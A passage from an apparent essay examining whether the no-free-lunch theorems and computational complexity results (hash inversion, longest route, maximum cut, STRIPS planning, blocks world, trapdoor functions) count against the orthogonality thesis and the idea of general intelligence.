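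They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is (2 + i) × i. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced simple sequences more often than chance would. That last test measured simplicity mostly by repetition, which is a narrow kind of regularity.

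Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner with a soft preference for simple answers can serve many subjects, so the no-free-lunch theorems shouldn't discourage anyone from building one. They concede a limit that matters for bounded agents. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, spend a fixed amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out many procedures that are short to write down but long to run. (Later models that reason at length before answering get round some of this.)

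In one of their calculations, a practitioner picks the best of 100 million candidate models by checking each against 20,000 test cases. With 99% probability, the winner's true error is within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Such a broad search needs relatively few test cases because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But it needs an enormous amount of computation, since someone has to train and run 100 million models, and they call the procedure impractical.

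### Simple in which language?

Goldblum and colleagues chose the arithmetic language in which they measured simplicity, and any measure of program length depends on such a choice. The standard defence is that one universal computer can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length, so complexities differ by at most a constant. Sterkenburg points out that two versions of the prior can still assign probabilities in any ratio to a particular sequence.

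Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how badly the choice of universal computer can distort a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighting each environment by 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hibbard builds a universal computer on which the one-bit program "1" produces an environment of his choice, and every other environment needs a very long program. On that computer, an agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, plus a contribution from all the others that Hibbard can make as small as he likes. If the chosen environment were noughts and crosses, the measure would rank agents almost entirely by their skill at that game.

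Dropping the preference for short programs doesn't help. Hibbard also defines a finite version of the measure, in which an environment is a machine with a limited number of states and all machines of the same size count equally. If no machine ever returns to a state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is one half when the rewards are 0 and 1.

The proof pairs up environments. For any environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, another is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and since it never returns, it can't use what it learned there. This extends the no-free-lunch result from choosing options on a list to acting over time, but only if the agent never returns to a state. Hibbard admits this condition may seem artificial, but defends it on the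 ground that the universe as a whole never exactly repeats itself. To avoid the result, he proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because such environments tend to resemble the physical world. That makes the measure useful, but only by assuming something about the world where the agents will operate.

### Learning the bias from experience

The fact that past problems had simple patterns does not by itself justify assuming that the next one probably will too. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the no-free-lunch argument applies again if the whole series of problems is treated as one large function from problem number to problem. If every such function is equally likely, then after a hundred problems with simple patterns, the hundred-and-first is still equally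 likely to be anything. Learning how to learn therefore also requires a bias.

Their worked example uses functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, 19^15 send 0 to each possible answer. One function that fits sends every number to itself, which is what most people would guess. Another, the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19, fits just as well and sends 0 to 9.

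Evolution doesn't get round this. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population in which every possible function is equally common among the creatures, and a creature survives each day only if it returns the number it is given. The survivors of tests on 4, 8 and 11 have made no mistakes, but when they are given 0 on the fourth day, only one in nineteen survives, which is no better than chance. Selection could produce creatures that generalise, but only if the original population contained more of some functions than others. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started from such a population, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

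For the same reason, they aren't satisfied with Goldblum and colleagues' appeal to the simplicity of real data. They ask what the data are simple relative to, and why the past success of simplicity should count. They propose favouring programs that are short given everything the learner already has, including its stored data, its software and whatever it can look up. *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" specify it for someone who has a copy or knows where to find one. This also deals with the choice of language, since any language the learner knows is part of what it has.

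The guarantee is again about log loss. A rival's advantage over this method can't exceed the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the learner lacks, plus a constant. A program with next year's sports results written into it will win, but nobody can write that program today. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better than their method, not that it will predict accurately. That seems the right standard for a general agent too, since losing to a rival that had the answer in advance shouldn't count as a failure.

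As its authors say, the proposal doesn't settle the matter for agents that have to run on real computers, because the ideal method is incomputable and the theory ignores time. An old argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg retells, shows that the incomputability is unavoidable. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence whose next symbol is always one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, so some program predicts it perfectly, while the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. Ebtekar and colleagues add that this program needs only about as much computing time as the predictor. Approximating the ideal method doesn't avoid the problem either, according to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), because different computable approximations don't always converge.

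Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the ideal works. Mixing all the candidates with any computable set of weights produces the same family of predictors, whether or not those weights favour short programs. The guarantee holds because every candidate has some weight. This is a serious objection to treating the universal prior as a proof of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a single learner can serve many subjects. However, a bounded agent can't consider every candidate, so it has to decide which ones to leave out.

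## Do the no-free-lunch theorems count against the orthogonality thesis?

A learner that leaves out some possibilities will do badly when one of them occurs. Several AI researchers cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that intelligence is always specialised. Most of them are arguing about how capable AI could become, not what goals it could have. But if no general problem-solver can exist, the two-part agent can't have a general search procedure, and the common argument for the orthogonality thesis fails.

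### The case against general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made this argument in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself repeatedly until it far surpasses people. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this because no method beats chance across all possible problems. He added that every intelligent system we know of is specialised, as humans are in being human, and he doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body.

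Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.) His main example is predicting coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of 50%, and after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips. It also does well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where the fixed rule does very badly. A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, which neither rule can do. So Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed rule, and a person is more general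 than Laplace's rule, even though none of them beats chance when every sequence is equally likely.

Yudkowsky also says that this generality sacrifices little performance. Over a thousand flips of a fair coin, the log loss of Laplace's rule is on average only about four bits more than the unavoidable thousand. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's loss is about 150 bits lower than that of always predicting 50%. But this example concerns prediction, and the results on the universal prior showed that a searcher can lose far more by being general.

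Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to the octopus. The motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, might be like the fixed rule and unable to learn a new body. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule also starts at 73%, but its estimate changes with evidence, and after a thousand flips of the 7% coin it would fall to about 13%. Even if the motor cortex can't adapt, Yudkowsky expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

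AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, points out that the theorems haven't stopped people from doing research and inventing things. This is a serious problem for Chollet's argument, because the theorems apply to brains as much as to computers. If they ruled out broad competence, they would rule out human science too. Any limit they set must be above what people have already done, and we can't tell from the theorems how far above.

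### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long worked at Meta, avoids this objection by denying that people have general intelligence either. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion. He gave chess as an example, saying people play it badly because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory.

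Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture can learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory (and data)". He thinks human brains and current AI models come close to this. He accepts that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree, but he finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone the 747.

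In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. With limited memory, time and attention, they say, people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive the rest.

In *Yann LeCun*, an older AI Podcast interview, LeCun calculated how many things a visual system could be built to recognise. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. Recognising something means answering yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) things a visual system could be built to recognise, and the brain can recognise hardly any of them.

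LeCun's count is correct but doesn't show that people are unusually specialised. A machine with B bits of memory can be set up in at most 2^B ways, so it can compute at most 2^B of the functions he counts. To cover them all, B would have to be a number with about 301,000 digits. Every physical system, including any future AI, can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of them.

His other example in that interview is more informative. He imagines a device that randomly shuffles the fibres between the eye and the brain. He says that even someone who had this device from infancy would never learn to see properly, because the visual cortex has mostly local connections and relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. Here the specialisation is real, but a different learner could do without it. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its next layer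 would learn shuffled images as easily as ordinary ones, but it would typically need more examples to learn ordinary images than a network with local connections would.

Hassabis's definition has the opposite weakness. The blind search in the rail network would also count as general, because it reaches every station given enough time and memory. He may well be right that brains can in principle learn anything computable, but it doesn't follow that they can do so with a reasonable amount of time and memory.

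Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This argument assumes that the general system prepares for every task in advance and that work on one task doesn't help with another.

Suppose instead that some preparation is useful for all tasks and takes 100 units of energy, and that each task then takes one more. A general system that does all the preparation before it learns its task will use 101 units. A specialist might need only a fifth of the preparation and use 21. The general system uses about five times as much energy on its first task, but by its tenth it has used 110 units, against 210 for ten separate specialists. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour the specialists far more. But how much extra energy a general system needs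 depends on how much the tasks share, which the energy argument leaves out.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative that is close to such a system. They want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything people do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They object to calling it general, partly because it covers only useful tasks, but the single-planner reading doesn't require useless tasks to be easy to learn in advance either.

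Their better evidence for specialisation comes from practice. When one neural network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make it worse at each, which is called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design and training aimed at that one problem. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could match AlphaFold unless it had separate parts for the two jobs, but an agent made of specialised parts can still be one agent.

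### What flexibility costs

Beren (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, uses the argument against orthogonality itself. He starts from something like the two-part agent, which has to plan again at every step by predicting the consequences of many possible actions and ranking them. This takes an enormous amount of computation.

Many AI systems do this work in advance. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without planning ahead. It ends up with either a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, or a table of how good each situation is. A policy learned for one reward may be terrible for another, just as the table of distances to Ashby is useless for getting to Brill.

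A system can specialise further by modelling less of the world. If it learns only from reward, it ignores facts that make no difference to that reward, and Beren notes that it can't recover them if its goal changes. A fully flexible agent would have to learn and keep everything that could matter to any possible goal. He concludes that complete separation of goal and intelligence is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. People and powerful neural networks are somewhere between the two ends.

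Beren calls this trade-off a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, but his argument is stronger than one based on the theorem. The theorem is about the number of tries, not time or memory, whereas Beren's argument is about the time it takes to plan and the memory it takes to keep unused facts. Working things out in advance would be an advantage even if every objective had a neat pattern. The size of that advantage varies, so it matters how steeply the time and memory an agent needs rise as it becomes more flexible. Beren expects this to affect whether the future contains a single general AI, several, or a great many narrow ones.

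In the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that someone could build an AI to pursue any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that one AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He argues only against the runtime version. He first put this distinction in a footnote, then moved it into the main text after a commenter complained that the design version is the core of the orthogonality thesis. Another commenter objected that the thesis concerns only what is possible.

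The commenters are right about the thesis. An AI that will only ever make paperclips doesn't need to be able to switch goals. It can learn a policy for making paperclips and forget whatever isn't relevant to that, so it needs less compute to run. The high compute requirement Beren describes is therefore evidence against the single-planner reading. If anything, it helps explain how the per-goal reading could be true even if the single-planner reading is false.

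A third commenter suggests that foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) have a limited kind of runtime orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that was plausible in their training data, which is roughly any goal a person might have. Those would be far fewer than all the tractable goals, though perhaps enough for many purposes.

### An orderly world and every possible goal

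AISafety.info gives the usual reply to no-free-lunch arguments, that an AI only has to do well in our structured universe. This is convincing as a reply to Chollet, but less so as a defence of the orthogonality thesis, which keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. The laws of physics determine which outcomes an action can lead to, but not how an agent scores those outcomes.

Suppose a robot controls three lamps and knows which switch works which lamp. There are eight lighting patterns, and 2^8 = 256 ways to give each pattern a score of 0 or 1. Reassigning the scores among the patterns always gives another of the 256, so this set of objectives is closed under permutation. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to the robot's search for a good pattern, even though its world is perfectly orderly.

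If someone has secretly chosen one pattern and says only "yes" or "no" to each attempt, the robot will need 4.5 tries on average. It can produce any pattern because it knows the wiring, but it can't work out from the wiring which pattern was chosen.

Knowing the wiring does help in one way. The robot could press the switches in thousands of sequences, all of which end in one of the eight patterns. A robot that understands the wiring won't try two sequences that lead to the same pattern, so it needs at most eight tries. In the theorem's terms, the set of possible scorings of sequences isn't closed under permutation, because two sequences with the same result always get the same score. A good world model can therefore prevent much wasted effort, but the order of the world doesn't help the robot choose between different outcomes.

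The orthogonality thesis is about more or less any goal, so its defenders can't dismiss a goal just because it is improbable. They therefore can't answer the no-free-lunch theorems just by saying that goals have structure too, and that the universal prior makes patterned goals far more likely than patternless ones.

A better answer is that an agent normally knows what it wants. If someone tells the robot to light the outer lamps and leave the middle one off, it does so on its first try. Like the searcher who could take a square root, the two-part agent can consult its objective before acting and rule out options without trying them, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

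Some agents don't know in advance what satisfies their objective. A model-free learner discovers what earns reward only by acting, so something like the theorem's limit applies to it. If rewards were assigned to situations without any pattern, no way of exploring would do better on average than any other. A person who wants to be happy but doesn't know what would make her happy is partly in this position. For such agents, the structured-world reply has to show that the source of the reward is structured, as well as the world.

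### Goals that no agent could hold

An agent can consult its objective only if it can store it, and most ways of scoring outcomes are far too large to store. Suppose an agent describes the world by 300 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular door is open. These facts have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible combinations, so a table that scores each combination 0 or 1 takes about 2 × 10^90 bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a memory that stored one bit on every atom would be too small by a factor of about 20 billion.

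Compression rarely helps. A memory of 10^80 bits can be in at most 2^(10^80) different states, so it can represent at most that many objectives, whatever code it uses. There are 2^(2 × 10^90) objectives, so the chance that this universe-sized memory could represent one picked at random is less than 1 in 2^(10^90). The same limit applies to specialists, so no physical agent could represent most of these objectives.

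The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all objectives, and nearly all of them are goals that no agent could have. The orthogonality thesis never covered such goals, since Bostrom and Armstrong both made exceptions for goals too complex for the agent. The theorem's result for the full set of objectives is therefore no evidence against either author's version of the thesis.

The set of goals that an agent could store is not closed under permutation. For example, the goal that a particular door be open is very short to state, and it scores half of the combinations 1 and the other half 0. Reshuffling its scores can produce any other way of scoring exactly half of the combinations 1, and hardly any of those would fit in the universe-sized memory. So if all storable goals are equally likely, some black-box methods must do better than others on average.

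Limiting the goals to storable ones doesn't by itself help black-box search much, because the storable goals include all the needles in the haystack. Specifying a needle takes 300 bits to list the answers that make up the single desired combination, plus a few more to mark it as a needle. Each of the 2^300 needles is therefore easy to store, and together they form a set closed under permutation. A black-box search for one of them would need about 10^90 tries on average. An agent that has the description can read off that the first door should be open, the second shut, and so on, and then plan how to bring this about.

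### One planner or many

These results affect the two readings of the thesis very differently. The theorems compare fixed methods by their average performance over many objectives. The per-goal reading allows a different agent for each objective, so equal averages don't refute it. For any objective, some search order begins with the best option, but this gives the per-goal reading little support because such an order is only a memorised answer.

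The theorems are a bigger problem for the single-planner reading. They refute it if the planner has to discover its goal by trial and error, even in a world whose workings it knows perfectly. Suppose each possible goal rewards exactly one option. The best specialist for a goal then needs one try, while any single planner needs on average about half as many tries as there are options, a gap too large for any modest factor to cover.

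Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually have in mind a planner that receives a description of its goal. The theorems neither rule out such a planner nor show that one exists. Even a short, complete description can be of little practical use, as when the goal is to find an input that gives a chosen output from a cryptographic hash function. Whether one planner can make good use of every tractable description depends on how much computation that takes, which the theorems don't measure.

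## Which objectives stay hard even when the agent knows them in full?

An agent that knows how its objective is defined can sometimes skip trial and error. To find the number whose square is 1,522,756, for example, it can take a square root, which is easy to compute. Many objectives have no known shortcut like this, and an agent may do little better than guessing even when it knows the objective in full.

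Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of the state of the universe to be 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is a published procedure that turns any digital file into a string of 512 bits. A laptop can run it on a short file in far less than a second, but changing one bit of the file scrambles the whole output, and nobody knows how to predict the result without running the procedure.

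Suppose an agent's objective is to arrange the universe so that the hash of its complete digital description is 512 zeros. Even if the agent had that description and could rearrange the universe at will, it would still have to find an arrangement that gives this hash. As far as anyone can tell, each new arrangement gives an output as random as 512 coin flips, so the agent should expect to make about 2^512, or 10^154, attempts. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had made 10^20 attempts a second since the Big Bang, the total would still be too small by a factor of about 10^36. Finding an output that begins with 20 zeros takes only about a million attempts, but each further zero doubles the number.

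Cryptographers treat SHA-512 as a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but infeasible to run backwards. Given the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient method should have more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and the evidence that SHA-512 is one is mostly that many capable people have tried to break it and failed.

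The no-free-lunch theorems don't explain this difficulty, because the agent has the objective's definition, which is short and quick to apply.

### One rail map, four objectives

More ordinary objectives than those involving hashes can also be hard, but a computer can easily find the shortest route between two stations on a rail map, even one with 300 stations and lines that form loops. It works outwards from the start and keeps only the shortest route to each station it reaches. Even if every station had a direct line to every other, there would be only 44,850 lines to consider.

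Keeping only the best route to each station no longer works when the objective is the longest route that doesn't visit any station twice. For example, Ashby, Brill, Corley and Denham might lie on a ring in that order, with a mile between neighbours. The longest route from Ashby to Corley is two miles, through either Brill or Denham. The longest route from Ashby to Brill is three miles, but it passes through Corley, so it can't be the first part of a route that ends there. The computer therefore has to keep track of which stations each route has used, and 300 stations have about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations. Better methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast on every map.

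The same happens if we divide the stations into two groups and count the lines between them. An engineer worried about storms might look for the division with the fewest such lines, since losing them would split the network. This minimum cut is easy to find. The smallest number of lines whose loss would separate two given stations always equals the largest number of routes between them that share no line, so a computer can keep adding routes, rerouting earlier ones where necessary, until no more fit.

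A transit company that charges extra for crossing between two fare zones might want to draw the zones so that as many lines as possible run between them. This is the maximum cut problem, and no known fast method solves it on every map.

In both pairs, the map and the options stay the same, and only the sign of the score changes. (The shortest route never visits a station twice, so forbidding repeat visits doesn't affect it.) For the two-part agent, this means replacing U with −U and leaving the world model unchanged, but the search that was fast for U may be useless for −U.

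### What "hard" means

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, though a method that took n^50 steps would be too slow to use in practice.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether a map has a route of at least 500 miles that visits no place twice is in NP, because a computer can quickly add up the miles of a proposed route and check it for repeats. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Finding the longest such route and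 the maximum cut are NP-hard.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete.

Labels such as NP-hard describe the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can have many easy instances. For example, if a rail map has no loops, there is only one route between any two stations, so the longest route is also the shortest. The labels apply to general problems rather than single instances, since someone could always write down the answer for one particular map.

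These hardness results also depend on unproved assumptions. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect P and NP differ, meaning that the hard problems in NP truly are hard, but that it isn't clear where a proof should start. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE either.

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The hypothesis, which is widely assumed to be true, is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lean, a program that checks proofs, had accepted the argument, but outside specialists had not yet reviewed it. Anthropic claimed the same result, according to The News International's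 *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. Even if the claim holds up, the new method takes more than polynomial time, so NP-hard problems would be somewhat easier than people thought, but still not tractable.

Other recent news points the other way. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic of an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. They don't settle the original claim, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of it may not be far off.

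### Planning is harder than finding a route

An agent's goals usually require changing the world step by step, not picking a route on a finished map. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies this kind of problem in STRIPS, a simple language for describing actions. The state of the world is a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can work, and effects, which are the conditions it makes true or false. For instance, moving block C from block A to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A.

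Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The planner knows the starting state, the goal and what every action does, and nothing happens by chance.

Planning can be hard even though finding a route on a map is easy. Helmert (2009) points out in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that planning takes polynomial time relative to the number of possible states, but not relative to the length of the problem's description. Sixty true-or-false conditions make a short list but allow 2^60 states, so the planner has to find a route on a map with about 10^18 stations.

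The shortest plan for an objective can also be extremely long. One example is a row of lamps, each with its own switch. A switch works only when all the lamps to its right are on, and pressing it turns its own lamp on and the lamps to its right off. Lighting all the lamps in a row of three takes seven presses, as the row goes from 000 (all off) through 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110 to 111. Sixty lamps take 2^60 − 1 presses, or about 37 billion years at one a second. No shortest plan for sixty lamps can be longer, because they have only 2^60 states. A plan with 2^60 steps or more would reach some state twice, and the steps between the two visits could be cut. An agent that only wanted the rightmost lamp on would need one press.

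A planner doesn't need much memory, even for plans this long. To find out whether a plan of at most 1,000 steps leads from one state to another, it can try every state as a midpoint and check whether 500 steps are enough for each half. It checks each half the same way, splitting it into parts of at most 250 steps, and so on. It has to remember only about ten midpoints at a time, though trying every midpoint could take an extremely long time.

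Bylander shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE by turning an arbitrary computation into a planning problem. The conditions record the contents of each memory cell and what the computer is about to do, and the actions carry out its steps. The goal is a single condition, that the computation accepts its input. A planner that was fast on all such problems could quickly answer any question that a computer with limited memory can answer at all.

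The goal in that proof is extremely simple, and all the difficulty comes from the actions. Whether a goal is tractable therefore depends on the kind of world the agent acts in, and may not be clear from the goal alone.

Planning can stay hard even when the actions are simple. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, study actions with just one precondition and one effect. Planning with these actions is still NP-hard, and whether it is NP-complete is an open question.

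Bylander did find that planning is tractable when actions have no preconditions, when each action has a single effect and never requires a condition to be false, or when each action has one precondition and the goal mentions only a limited number of conditions. These cases seem to need quite different algorithms, and he calls his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planning by a general method with no special knowledge of its subject. He expected research on general planning to turn into the study of many special kinds of planning problem, each with its own techniques.

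### Stacking blocks

*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) shows that the difficulty of planning can depend on whether an agent wants any plan or the best one. The agent has to rearrange stacks of equal-sized blocks, moving one block at a time, on a table with room for all of them. Finding some plan is easy because the agent can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

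Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because blocks can get in each other's way. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its place, so one of them has to go on the table first, and the plan takes three moves instead of two. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. When there are many deadlocks, moving one block to the table may resolve several of them, and it is hard to find the fewest blocks that resolve them all. Without deadlocks, a simple method always finds the shortest plan.

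Gupta and Nau asked several prominent planning researchers how hard the problem is when the goal specifies where every block must end up. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously hard. It turned out to be as hard as the general version.

The quick method for deadlocked problems never uses more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan. It leaves blocks that are already in their final positions and moves every other block at most twice, while any plan has to move each of those other blocks at least once. So an agent that accepts a plan up to twice the minimum length has a tractable goal.

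### Settling for a good answer

Some other NP-hard objectives also become tractable if a good answer is enough. For the maximum cut, one can assign each station to a zone by flipping a coin. Each line then has a 50% chance of running between the zones, so on average half of all the lines do, which is at least half of the maximum. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time method that achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum on average. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 94.1%.

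The longest route is much harder to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum length, whether 50% or 0.1%.

Guaranteeing a route at least half as long as the longest, counting length in lines, is NP-hard because a method that did so could be used to improve itself. Suppose every line on the map is replaced with a copy of the whole map. If the longest route on the original has length L, the longest on the enlarged map has length roughly L², because each of its L legs can be a route of length L. A route half that long must either have at least 0.71 × L legs or contain a leg at least 0.71 × L long, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. Either gives a route on the original map about 71% as long as the longest. Repeating the trick gives 84%, then 92%, and eventually any percentage below 100. But getting arbitrarily close to 100% is NP-hard.

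The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how the agent scores second-best answers. An agent that gets a point for every line between the two zones can do quite well in polynomial time. An agent that gets a point only when the number of lines is the maximum has an NP-hard goal, even though the same divisions are best for both agents.

### What the thesis concedes

None of these results contradicts the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which already makes an exception for intractable goals. Armstrong's version is weaker, because an intelligent agent could have the hash goal and fail to achieve it.

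The strong orthogonality thesis would be true by definition if any difficulty could count as part of the goal. To avoid this, Arbital counts only the difficulty of working out which actions in the world would achieve the goal. If agents had special trouble staying committed to some goals, or designing successors that shared them, that would count against the thesis. Complexity results are about the difficulty of finding plans, so they don't bear on whether agents would have such trouble.

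An online discussion titled *orthogonality thesis proof that strong form does not hold* raises a different objection, that an environment can handicap an agent because of what it wants. For example, a factory might scan its visitors' minds and turn away anyone who wants paperclips for their own sake. A person who was only paid to make them could then do better than a paperclip maximiser. A participant replies that the strong form holds if the environment responds only to what agents do, but that counterexamples are easy to construct if it can also respond to what they are. That seems right, so the strong form needs an exception for such environments.

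Complexity results don't refute the single-planner reading either, since it requires efficiency only on tractable goals. They do suggest where a single planner might have trouble, because Bylander's tractable cases seem to need different algorithms. With three algorithms, a planner can check which case applies, or alternate between all three and take at most about three times as long as the right one would alone. With a million kinds of tractable goal, each needing its own algorithm and none easy to recognise, the same approach could take a million times as long. A single planner's efficiency therefore depends on how many different algorithms tractable goals need, which hasn't been established in complexity theory.

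### Objectives that need a key

Some objectives are easy for an agent that knows a secret and close to impossible for everyone else. The product of the primes 7,907 and 7,919 is 62,615,533. Someone who knows only the product and tries dividing it by each prime in turn will find a factor on the 999th attempt. Someone who already knows one factor can find the other with a single division. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Functions like this, which are easy to reverse only with extra information, are called trapdoor functions.

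A vault could have the product of two large primes written on its door and open when someone types in the primes. For each vault, some agent can open it at once because it has the right primes in memory. If that makes the goal tractable, the per-goal reading holds for every vault. But there are more than 10^590 possible vaults, so no single planner could store all the answers, and computing them would take far too long if factoring is as hard as people think. The single-planner reading is then false when the planner is judged against agents that already have the primes, even though it knows that the prime factors of the number on each door would open it.

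For the trip to Ashby, counting the work that went into the specialist's table made the comparison much fairer to a general planner. Counting that kind of work doesn't help here, because whoever made the vault chose two primes and multiplied them, so making the key took almost no work.

A better answer is to compare agents that have the same data. A specialist without the primes can't open the vault either, so the general planner is no less efficient than that specialist. This fits the ordinary idea that failing to guess a password doesn't make someone stupid. In practice, an agent without the primes may also have other options, such as asking the owner, finding the note where the owner wrote them down, or drilling through the door.

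However, this answer requires us to separate what an agent knows from how well it thinks, which isn't always easy. Someone who has known a woman for thirty years may need only a minute to choose a present she'll love, while an equally clever stranger with the same goal has to ask around for a week. The friend's advantage comes partly from knowing facts about her and partly from practice at judging what would suit her.

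The table of distances to Ashby is a similar mixture. The planner could work out everything in it from the map, so it is a kind of stored thinking. In principle, so are the vault's primes, since anyone could work them out from the number on the door, but that would take far longer. If an agent can quickly rebuild what a specialist has stored, it loses little by starting without it. Evolved instincts and trained skills presumably lie somewhere between a table that takes seconds to rebuild and a key that nobody could recover in practice.

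## How do deceptive and sparse objectives defeat generic search?

As far as anyone knows, the factoring vault is hard for every agent that doesn't already have the primes. Other objectives are easy for one search method and nearly hopeless for another, even when both receive the same scores. In a deceptive objective, local improvements lead away from the best solution. A sparse objective gives almost every candidate the same score, so the scores can't guide a search until it happens to succeed.

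### A trap with five switches

The usual example of deception is the trap function. *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* credits the five-bit version to Ackley (1987) and to Deb and Goldberg (1991). Imagine a row of five switches, of which u are on. The score is

5 if u = 5, and 4 − u otherwise.

A row of five switches scores 4 when all are off. Each switch turned on lowers the score by 1, until four are on and the score is 0. Turning on the fifth raises it to 5.

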